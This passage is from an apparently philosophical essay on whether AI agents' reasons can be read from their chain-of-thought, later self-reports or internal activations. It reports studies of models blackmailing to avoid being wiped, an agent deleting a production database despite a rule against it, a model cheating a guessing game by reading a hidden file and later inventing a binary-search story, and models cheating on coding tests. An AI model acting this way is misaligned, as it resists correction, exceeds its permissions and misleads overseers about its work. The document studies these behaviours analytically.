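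This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For sentences about self-preservation it was about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a change in the rate of blackmail from 50% to 54% would produce a divergence of about 0.003. These sentences were also the easiest to remove. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect, and Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about self-preservation were closer to rationalisations than to causes.

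In the experiment, it hardly mattered whether the model wrote that survival came first. The researchers present this as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation played no part, since the network might represent something that the model's sentences do not express. Deleting a sentence about survival also leaves the emails about the wipe in place, so the model can still take the wipe into account when it makes its plan. The result is therefore compatible with the model having acted to survive. Changing the situation is a different experiment, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that removing one instruction from a blackmail prompt had a large effect.

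The planning sentences are limited evidence of motive because they state means and not ends. "The most direct approach would be to send Kyle an email" shows how the model intended to stop the wipe, but not why. It might have wanted to survive, or to protect the company's existing strategy, which the emails describe Alex as committed to.

Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point reduced blackmail much more, in some cases to zero. Experiments with handwritten errors, including Jia and Mu's, may therefore understate how much models depend on what they write.

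An attentive reader cannot easily tell which sentences mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of a reasoning step a, added to the text so far s, as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its eventual answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability once it has added the step. In one attempt at a geometry problem, the model remarked that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, which had no effect. A similar remark about the coordinates of one point raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Only about 2% of one small model's steps had a clear effect. Language models that read the text were poor at identifying these steps, and when the answer was correct they remained poor even after training for the purpose.

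Sometimes no step in a model's chain of thought clearly affects its answer. Du and colleagues asked a model to judge whether people had behaved wrongly in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step with a clear effect, compared with only 15% with a hint. So in most of the hinted runs, the model's answer was practically certain before it wrote its reasons.

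### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Many of these doubts come from tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If a prompt contains the words "the answer is A", the model can use them without needing to mention them. Perhaps models state their reasoning more reliably when they have to write it out to do the task.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides the main evidence for this. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues took work to decipher, such as an email exchange that revealed that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the right solution a probability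 of 1% or less when it had to answer immediately. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

Jia and Mu's results support the same conclusion. They let a small model, Gemma 2, continue from a false step and counted how often it ended with a wrong answer. The rate was 3.9% on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The false steps were numerical in the arithmetic test and verbal in the others, but this does not seem to explain the difference, because numerical errors led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* observes that a model that ignores a false step and answers correctly may be behaving as we would want. Even so, its answer did not depend on that step.

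In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early a classifier could predict a model's final answer from its internal values with how early another model could identify the answer from the text. On questions that mainly required recall, the classifier could predict R1's answer long before the other model could identify it. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at nearly the same rate. The measure of the mismatch, which is zero when both improve at the same rate, fell from 0.417 on the recall questions to 0.012 on the science questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so even on hard questions a model's answer can be predictable from its internal values before it is identifiable from its text.

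An investigator may be able to infer an agent's reason from a chain-of-thought that never states it. METR had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue. That model recognised 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that had not.

However, METR's result of three in 21,272 is limited evidence that models report their reasons accurately, because it uses a "relaxed" standard, which a model meets by either showing every major step or acknowledging the clue. In METR's hypothetical example, a model receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model passes because it shows the whole calculation, even though it gives a false reason for doing it. Models did not reliably meet a strict standard, which requires them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clues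 were complex.

The same split could occur in an agent. Planning blackmail or sabotage takes several steps, which a model may well have to write down, whereas preferring the quickest way to finish a task takes none. The argument from hard tasks therefore gives us grounds to expect an agent's text to include its plan, but much weaker grounds to expect it to include its motive. The argument may not apply at all to an action as simple as the PocketOS deletion, which took a single short command.

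### When the text selects a reason

A chain-of-thought determines a single reason for an action if the model writes that a consideration favours the action, takes the action much less often when it continues without that consideration, and states no other consideration with a similar effect. Suppose the PocketOS agent had written beforehand that deleting the volume would clear the mismatch, but rarely deleted the volume when it continued without writing this. Causalists and followers of Anscombe could then agree on the agent's reason, unless the causalists suspected a deviant causal chain.

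If an agent states two reasons, researchers can remove them separately and together. Imagine that it writes both that deleting a volume will clear a mismatch and that nobody uses the volume, and that it goes on to delete the volume in 80 of 100 continuations. Here are four results they might get, again out of 100:

| Deletions without the mismatch | Deletions without the disuse | Deletions without either | Likely interpretation |
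|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | The agent acted to clear the mismatch |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | Both reasons contributed |
| 80 | 80 | 10 | Either reason was enough by itself |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | The text does not select a reason |

When both reasons contributed, or either was enough on its own, "Why did the agent delete the volume?" has a determinate answer that cites both. Researchers who removed only one reason at a time would miss the second case, because removing either sentence alone would seem to make no difference. If deletions stay at 80 whichever sentences they remove, the agent may still have acted to clear the mismatch, since the evidence of the mismatch remains in its input.

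Real results would be less clear-cut. If the number of deletions fell to 76 without one sentence and to 50 without the other, we would know how much each sentence mattered, but no number marks where a slight influence becomes one of the agent's reasons. This is the same kind of vagueness as in the crowded party example, and we can avoid it the same way, by reporting the numbers.

A run may also contain no stated reason. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, placed agents in 35 simulated workplace scenarios in which something threatened their goals and a harmful action was available. They checked each chain-of-thought for awareness of the threat and of the harmful option, recognition that taking that option would be wrong, and a justification for the choice. They found that models may act harmfully without showing that they understand the situation or explaining their actions.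 *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases with no planted hint where the model gives no false reason, but a reader could not have predicted its action from its reasoning.

An agent that writes down no reason for an action may still have had one. A driver who brakes for a child has a reason, though she says nothing to herself about it. Levy and colleagues point out that a model has to write down only what its later steps need. A follower of Anscombe can accept this, because the driver understands what she is doing without putting it into words. But we believe the driver understands her action partly because she could tell us about it if we asked. If an agent wrote nothing, we would need some other evidence that it understood its action in the same way.

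## What an agent says afterwards about why it acted

We can ask a driver why she braked even if she said nothing to herself beforehand. We can also ask an agent why it acted, as Crane did at PocketOS when he got his apology. The agent's answer is a self-report. Because it comes after the action, it cannot be part of the reasoning behind the action, as a chain-of-thought can. At best it is evidence of a reason the agent already had.

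### A new computation on a longer text

Let c be all the text in an agent's input when it acts, a the action, q the later question and r the agent's answer. The software draws the action from P(a | c) and the answer from P(r | c, a, q). The same network computes both probabilities, but the second input also contains the action, its results and the question. An agent asked "Why did you delete our production database?" learns from the question what was on the volume, which it may not have known when it issued the command. An answer can be highly probable because it fits the question and the record, whether or not it describes what made the action probable.

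The agent can draw on information that an outsider reading the transcript lacks, though. In a standard language model, the internal values computed at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding a question at the end therefore leaves the values for the earlier text unchanged, and the model can use them when it answers. If it represented the volume as disposable just before deleting it, that representation is still available. Some products remove the chain-of-thought from earlier turns, which changes the text and so the values. If the text is intact, the model's design makes an accurate report possible but does not guarantee one.

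### The secret number

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, about a choice they had not made. The models saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", but the experimental software wrote "DONE" into the record for them. When a later message asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten.

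The text before the question was the same in every run, so the model's internal state at that point was the same too. If one run reports option 3 and another option 7, the difference can only have arisen when the software randomly sampled the answer, so neither run was reporting a choice the model had already made. Removing the randomness would not reveal an earlier choice, because a model that always answered 7 would only show which answer is most likely after it reads the question.

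Models can stick to a secret choice if it is written in the text they are given. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that answer about 99.9% of the probability. When the software drew a choice at random and added it to the record, later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had made the choice earlier. The same error is possible with reasons. When asked why they had chosen an option, the models gave explanations that fitted whatever choice was now in the record. In a control, the instructions had supplied both a choice and a reason for it (the option was even-numbered), and the models repeated that reason. A model can therefore explain a choice fluently even if the choice came from a random draw.

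Extending this to reasons requires some care. The question required an answer beginning "I chose index N because", which ruled out O'Brien's answer, "No reason", and few people would have a reason for picking one of ten arbitrary options. More importantly, the argument from identical states rules out a hidden decision but not a hidden reason. If an agent deletes a volume in three of a hundred runs whose text is identical up to the command, only the random draw determines which three. But in all hundred runs the model may have represented deletion as a way to clear a mismatch, just as someone torn between two jobs has reasons for each before she decides. A report that cited clearing the mismatch as a reason could then be true.

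### Schoolbook addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model gave a false account of a calculation it had performed. In the secret-number game, by contrast, the models had made no earlier choice that they could misreport. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together the two paths produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

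The model's training data contained many explanations of carrying and presumably no descriptions of the model's own circuits, so the model probably reproduced the usual explanation. This is a clear misreport, but of a method rather than a reason. Most people who know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15 have no idea how their brains retrieve it. An agent could likewise be wrong about how it found an access token and right about why it was looking for one. The example does undermine the habit of trusting a self-report because it sounds right, since the model described a plausible and correct way to add that it had not used.

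### Kimi's two answers

A model's answer about its action sometimes depends on whether the question treats the action as the model's own. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which reports the R1 experiment, also describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, had to find a secret number in at most 15 guesses. The program that told it "higher" or "lower" was wrong 30% of the time. The program's code showed which file held the number, and the model often just read that file. When the researchers then asked whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 answers. When they described the same conduct in the third person in a fresh prompt, it never said yes.

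So the model could recognise the shortcut as illegitimate, and the researchers suspect that it had rationalised what it did. In a third question, they said that they had no logs and would disqualify any model with an illegitimate solution, and they asked for an explanation. In 4 of 20 answers, Kimi invented a story about using binary search.

None of these answers settles whether Kimi read the file because it thought this was allowed. The third-person verdict shows what the model concludes when it assesses the conduct from outside, and people often condemn in others what seemed fine when they did it themselves. The invented story shows that the model could see a reason to hide the shortcut once someone had threatened to disqualify it. The first-person answer might be accurate. *Model Incrimination*, a later version of the study, tentatively argues that Kimi did not believe it was going against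 the user's wishes, though confounding factors limited the researchers' confidence. But we would have to learn that from other experiments, because the model's answer changes with the wording of the question.

### Experiments on introspection

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly hypothesises that a language model, with suitable questioning, can access facts about its computation that outsiders could not reliably recover from its behaviour.

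An agent's accurate answer about itself does not establish that it has special access to its own workings. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Song and colleagues then showed that the report depended on the style of the sentence and not on the actual setting, so any careful reader could have inferred the temperature equally well.

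Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) avoids this problem by changing the model's activations directly. Lindsey added a pattern that represents some concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude models sometimes said yes and correctly named the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that models detect injected concepts at moderate rates with no false alarms, and that this ability comes from the training that follows learning to predict text.

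*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) is the sceptics' main reply. The researchers added trials in which they left the model's internal values unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two openly available models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still could not tell the two interventions apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to make the distinction.

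Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard for introspection: the model must represent its own states as such, not merely respond to them. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some value crossed a threshold would detect injections without meeting this standard. The standard seems too demanding for reports of reasons. The woman with the umbrella can report her reason by thinking about the rain, without inspecting her beliefs, and her report is good evidence if what led her to take the umbrella also leads her to give that reason.

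Timing also matters, because a question about an agent's reasons usually concerns something it did earlier. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), initially thought that a model detected injections better when asked about itself, because it did worse when asked about another AI model. They then asked a first-person question about a past injection. When the injection was in the network's early layers, the model did about as badly as it had with the third-person question. They now attribute the difference to prompt length.

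Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, offer more encouraging evidence. They ask both whether a self-report is accurate and whether it is grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had a hidden weight p for each of five attributes, such as noise and price, and preferred the option with the higher score

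U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

where x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. The weights were random, so common sense could not reveal them, and the researchers never trained the model to report them. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute and compared its answers with the weights that its choices implied. Early in training, the model already chose well, but the correlation between reported and actual weights was only 0.25. Later it rose to 0.83, while the quality of the choices improved only modestly.

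To test for grounding, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their weights. They then measured which of the newly trained parameters mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means that the same parameters matter in the same proportions for both tasks. Activating only the parameters that mattered most for one task restored much more of the other task in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

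This is some evidence against the premise that an AI agent's statements, computation and dispositions never support the same reason. In the models that reported accurately, all three indicated roughly the same weights. However, the method can distinguish groups of models but can't be used to validate any one model. Atkinson and colleagues allow that some accurate models may be correct confabulators, whose reports are right but come from somewhere else. Smaller Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also chose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of the truth.

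Models' descriptions of their general character can also be partly accurate. For *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them broadly harmful, and then retrained them on correct material. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with their behaviour, with a correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. But after retraining, the trivia models rated their harmfulness at 0.14 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while the researchers' test gave 0.43, though the test counted only the worst of ten responses to each prompt.

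Both experiments concern what a model tends to do, and a tendency may not explain a particular action. Someone can know that she usually cares about noise and be wrong about why she bought this washing machine. *Why Did My Model Do That?* again comes closest to testing particular actions. Another Kimi model, K2.5, sometimes warned investors that a company's technology served the surveillance of ethnic minorities. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, and removing the surveillance from the documents did reduce the warnings more than any other single change. But the model gave the same ranking when it judged the record as an outsider, so its self-report, though probably right, may not have required privileged access.

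### How well humans report their reasons

A common reply is that humans are no better. Anthropic remarks that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers is a double standard. The argument relies on experiments going back to the 1970s.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described many experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of nylon stockings favoured the rightmost pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In another, students assessed a job applicant after reading a file in which the experimenters had varied details such as whether she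 had spilled coffee. The students' reports of what had influenced them were mostly inaccurate, but agreed closely with the guesses of people who had never seen the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would, by drawing on shared ideas about what usually causes what.

A more dramatic case comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's halves to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux (1978) showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow. When they asked him why he had picked the shovel, he said that one needs it to clean out the chicken shed.

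In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons, and a few cited details that only the rejected photograph had, such as earrings. This closely resembles the secret-number game, in which the explanation also fits whatever choice is on record.

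Later critics have narrowed what these results establish. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson identified causes by comparing groups, whereas each participant had experienced only one condition and so could not make that comparison. Newell and Shanks (2014) suggest that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the pair they had just examined when they saw no difference. Position would then have affected the choice only through that comparison, and the shoppers would have been right to deny that position was their reason. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people report quite accurately what they are attending to while they work on a task, and make mistakes mainly when asked to explain themselves later.

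The split-brain case involves a severed connection between the hemispheres, so it shows what a speaker does without the relevant information, but not how often healthy people lack it. Pinto and colleagues (2017) also found two patients who could report objects anywhere in their field of vision, which casts doubt on the idea that such patients have two separate minds. In the choice blindness research, participants were explaining choices they had never made. This doesn't show that people explain their real choices wrongly, although the researchers found surprisingly little difference between the two kinds of explanation.

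The parity argument is therefore right that a self-report does not become worthless because the speaker sometimes confabulates, or we would have to ignore what people say about themselves too. But if humans are unreliable in certain conditions, that is a reason to distrust humans in those conditions, not to trust machines in them. We also know more about when to believe people. For example, a man who has planned a trip for weeks can usually say why he is going. Nobody has yet worked out comparable conditions for believing AI agents, and the answers of Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that they would have to include how the question is worded.

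False self-reports also don't show that questions about reasons lack determinate answers, in humans or in machines, because a report can be false only if there is a fact it gets wrong. Researchers could tell that the patient's story about the chicken shed was false because they knew about the snow, and that Haiku's story about carrying was false because they had traced the computation.

### Whether an apology commits the agent

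Peters (2022) offers a different reply to the parity argument in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*. People who give reasons for a decision often regulate their later conduct to fit what they said. Suppose a manager says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, when in fact she disliked his accent. Her colleagues now expect her to apply the same standard to the next applicant, and she will probably try to. Her explanation was false, but it makes her future decisions more predictable. Peters argues that AI systems that generate explanations don't regulate themselves in this way, so people who are used to how humans give reasons may trust them too much.

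Work on choice blindness provides some support for the part of this claim about humans. Johansson, Hall and colleagues later found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found a similar shift in political opinions, which lasted at least a week and was larger when people had argued for the opinion the experimenters had falsely attributed to them.

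The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that giving a reason involves commitment. Someone who asserts something takes responsibility for what follows from it, and must withdraw it if it conflicts with something else they have to accept. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied this standard to Claude Sonnet. The model first opposed a ban on AI companions, partly because they comfort lonely people. Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would weaken its position and that a ban might become defensible, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that it described revising its view without quite doing so. One conversation about a hypothetical finding is weak evidence, and Muhammad concedes that ordinary human talk often fails to meet the standard too.

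An agent that apologises for deleting a database and says it should have checked first appears to commit itself to checking next time. The apology may have some effect within the same session, since it is now part of the agent's input. But the PocketOS agent deleted a database even though its input already included a rule against destructive commands. In a new session the apology has no effect unless someone has saved it, because writing it did not change the model's parameters.

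What models say they would do can be a poor guide to what they do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) first asked models whether they would take shortcuts in imagined dilemmas, then gave them programming tasks in which one test contradicted the correct solution. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 83 of 120 tasks, although it openly explained the conflict and asked for a corrected test in 70 of those 83 cases. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut twice and cheated in all 120 tasks. Across models and levels of pressure, the correlation between stated willingness and cheating was 0.08, close to zero. The models' predictions were about imagined situations and weren't apologies. Nobody seems to have compared how agents behave when they can and can't see their own earlier apology.

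Such a comparison might find an effect, because DeepSeek R1 often argued that it should act consistently with the previous instance that had supposedly left it a note. A developer who saved an agent's apologies and showed them to later sessions might get something like the self-regulation that Peters describes, though how consistently R1 followed the note depended heavily on how the researchers had worded it. The developer would also be supplying much of what a person's own memory and conscience supply. Even an apology that did bind the agent would affect only what it does next. If the agent says that it deleted a volume to clear a mismatch, and that was not the reason at the time, acting consistently with the statement later cannot make it the reason.

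## Internal computation as the source of the agent's reasons

An investigator who thinks that reasons are causes can look for them in the network's computation instead of relying on what the agent writes before or after it acts. This computation produces every command, and if some consideration moved the agent to issue a command, part of the computation should correspond to that consideration. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine being able to record and alter anything in a human brain, and recall that many authors expected good explanations of thought to remain a long way off even then. Researchers often have this access to neural networks, but they still have to infer the mechanism that produced an action from the numbers in the network, and then infer the agent's reason from that mechanism.

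### Reading, tracing and intervening

Researchers can read a network's internal values, or activations, by training a probe, a small classifier like the one that located the pieces in the board game Othello. They have to label the probe's training examples, for instance by marking which storage volumes belong to staging. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no such labels, rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

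A probe can succeed even if the agent makes no use of the information, so researchers also intervene on the model's activations. Many of their methods build on activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes as three passes through the model. Researchers run the model on the original prompt, run it again on a prompt that lacks the relevant information, and then repeat one of these runs with one component's activation copied from the other. If the output changes, that component matters. By testing many components and connections, researchers can identify a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces most of the behaviour by itself.

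*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an example from the interpretability company Goodfire in which the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Researchers traced how the model's internal features influenced one another and found a group of 18 neurons (single values within a layer) connected with the film. When they removed this group, the model answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, "Scar" still had a probability of 0.91.

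Disabling neurons can show that a model needs them, but not that they carry the relevant information. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. There was therefore no sign that the neurons held information about a particular capital, such as Paris. Similarly, an agent might need some internal state to issue any command, and disabling that state would prevent a deletion without revealing a reason for it.

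### What causal abstraction claims

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. According to Geiger and colleagues, there must be a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the two have matching effects. If L is the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network, the requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

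where ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and τ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's terms.

Their example is an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks have the same result. The example also includes a small network in which two neurons have equal values exactly when the first two inputs match. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy these neurons' values from a run where the first two inputs match into a run where they do not. The network then gives the output that the algorithm would give if someone had changed the result of its first check.

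Such a test comes close to what causalism requires, because it can help rule out deviant cases like the climber's. Suppose an agent is about to delete a volume that it represents as belonging to staging, and researchers replace that representation with the corresponding one from a run with a production volume. If the agent then rarely deletes the volume, the original representation was causing the deletion through its content, not merely by making the idea of deletion prominent.

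The weak point is the translation between the network's internal states and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. They also matched an algorithm for a grammatical task to language models with random parameters, and the match passed 100% of their interchange tests. These models had learned nothing, so the match came from the translation. Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always. Without some such limit, an investigator could find, even in an untrained network, the belief that a volume was disposable.

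### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even with strict criteria, one behaviour can have many mechanistic explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They then took two different algorithms for XOR and found that both could be matched perfectly to the network's neurons, in 159 ways in total.

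The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number, so a model that has to do many things may have fewer rival explanations. The researchers accept that large language models could be different, but think anyone who believes this has to demonstrate it.

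Yavuz's results suggest that the problem remains in language models. For questions like the *Lion King* riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that could switch a model's answer and tested all 4,096 subsets. Two subsets that shared no neurons could each switch the answer in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

However, different circuits may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the connections distinctive to each group also worked on the other group's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers conclude that a difference in structure does not by itself establish a difference in mechanism.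 Their method did detect different mechanisms in small models that had them.

Other work limits what can be inferred from a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task accounted for the model's behaviour on another version in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that when they built circuits from large components, disabling the circuit for one task reduced accuracy about as much as disabling the circuit for a different task. Such a circuit may be machinery that the model uses for almost everything, in which case it cannot explain why an agent deleted a volume instead of asking about it.

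This multiplicity does not always make an agent's reasons indeterminate. If two sets of neurons both represent that a volume holds an outdated credential, and either would lead to the deletion, the agent has one reason that the network stores twice. Rival algorithms pose a harder problem because they involve different intermediate steps. Suppose an agent deletes volumes only when they are unused and belong to staging. On one account of its computation, it weighs these two considerations separately, while on another it first combines them into a judgement that the volume is disposable and then acts on that. If both accounts passed every test, there might be no fact about which was right, but the agent would still have deleted the volume because it was unused and belonged to staging. The reason would be indeterminate only if the two accounts implied incompatible reasons, and the experiments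 on XOR do not show that this happens.

### Chalmers's thought log

Even after settling on one mechanism, researchers would still have to determine what its states represent and what role they play. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers points out that a list of active concepts doesn't settle either question. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents an earthquake, it may believe that one has happened or want one to happen. Researchers therefore need to know the system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case.

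Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would list these attitudes as they occur. In his simplified example, a chess player's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Such a log could still omit the reason for an action. For the man who poisoned Charles, it would list both wishes without showing which one he acted on. Chalmers suggests an extension, "reason logging", that would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. For a causalist, an accurate reason log would come close to a list of truthmakers.

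Existing methods are far from thought logging, which Chalmers himself treats as a long-term project. Researchers can edit one layer of a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people to fly there to see it, but the edited model does not mention the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". It is hard to say whether this model believes the tower is in Rome. Probes can find only the propositions that researchers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected features, but these mostly correspond to concepts. It is also not obvious that any of these methods can distinguish a goal from a belief.

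*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to log. If several incompatible interpretations fit an agent equally well, a problem familiar from Quine and Davidson, the log will depend on its designer's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

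Chalmers has some room to reply because his proposal does not depend on interpretivism. Many of the theories of mental content he discusses appeal both to information (what a state correlates with) and to use (what it leads the system to do). He accepts that use alone often leaves content indeterminate, but information can help narrow it down. Suppose a state leads an agent to delete volumes, so it might represent either "staging" or "disposable". If the state occurs with every staging volume, including important ones, and never with a useless production volume, "staging" is the better interpretation.

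### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current internal methods cannot distinguish attitudes that play similar roles. A cook who throws away a mushroom because it might be poisonous treats it as poisonous without believing that it is. Philosophers call this acceptance. It guides action much as belief does, but it depends more on what is at stake. If the PocketOS agent represented the volume as belonging to staging, it may have believed this or only accepted it. To find out, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence across many situations, which a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones would not do.

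Friedman and Duede's argument also applies to intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can represent "hat" as the last word of a line before reaching it, while "cat" also influences how the line develops. Williams took this as evidence that such states lack the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people committed to one plan often act in ways that keep a second available. The same internal evidence therefore fits both a committed planner and an uncommitted one.

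This is a good argument about how to interpret internal states, but it does not show that behaviour makes claims about the agent's reasons true. Doctors had to observe patients to learn that a certain bacterium causes cholera, but the cause is still the bacterium. The argument does show that the activations in a single run cannot determine the agent's reason by themselves, because what a state represents depends partly on when else it would occur and what effects it would have then.

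### Acting while representing the act as wrong

One circuit could drive an action while another represents the action as wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes registers an action as transgressive while performing it, which may be an example. The agent can still have a determinate reason in such a case. A man who smokes for pleasure, knowing that smoking is bad for him, has a clear reason for smoking, and his knowledge of the harm is not part of it. A causalist can likewise say that if the driving circuit represents deletion as a way to finish the task, that was the agent's reason, and that the other circuit matters for how severely we judge the agent.

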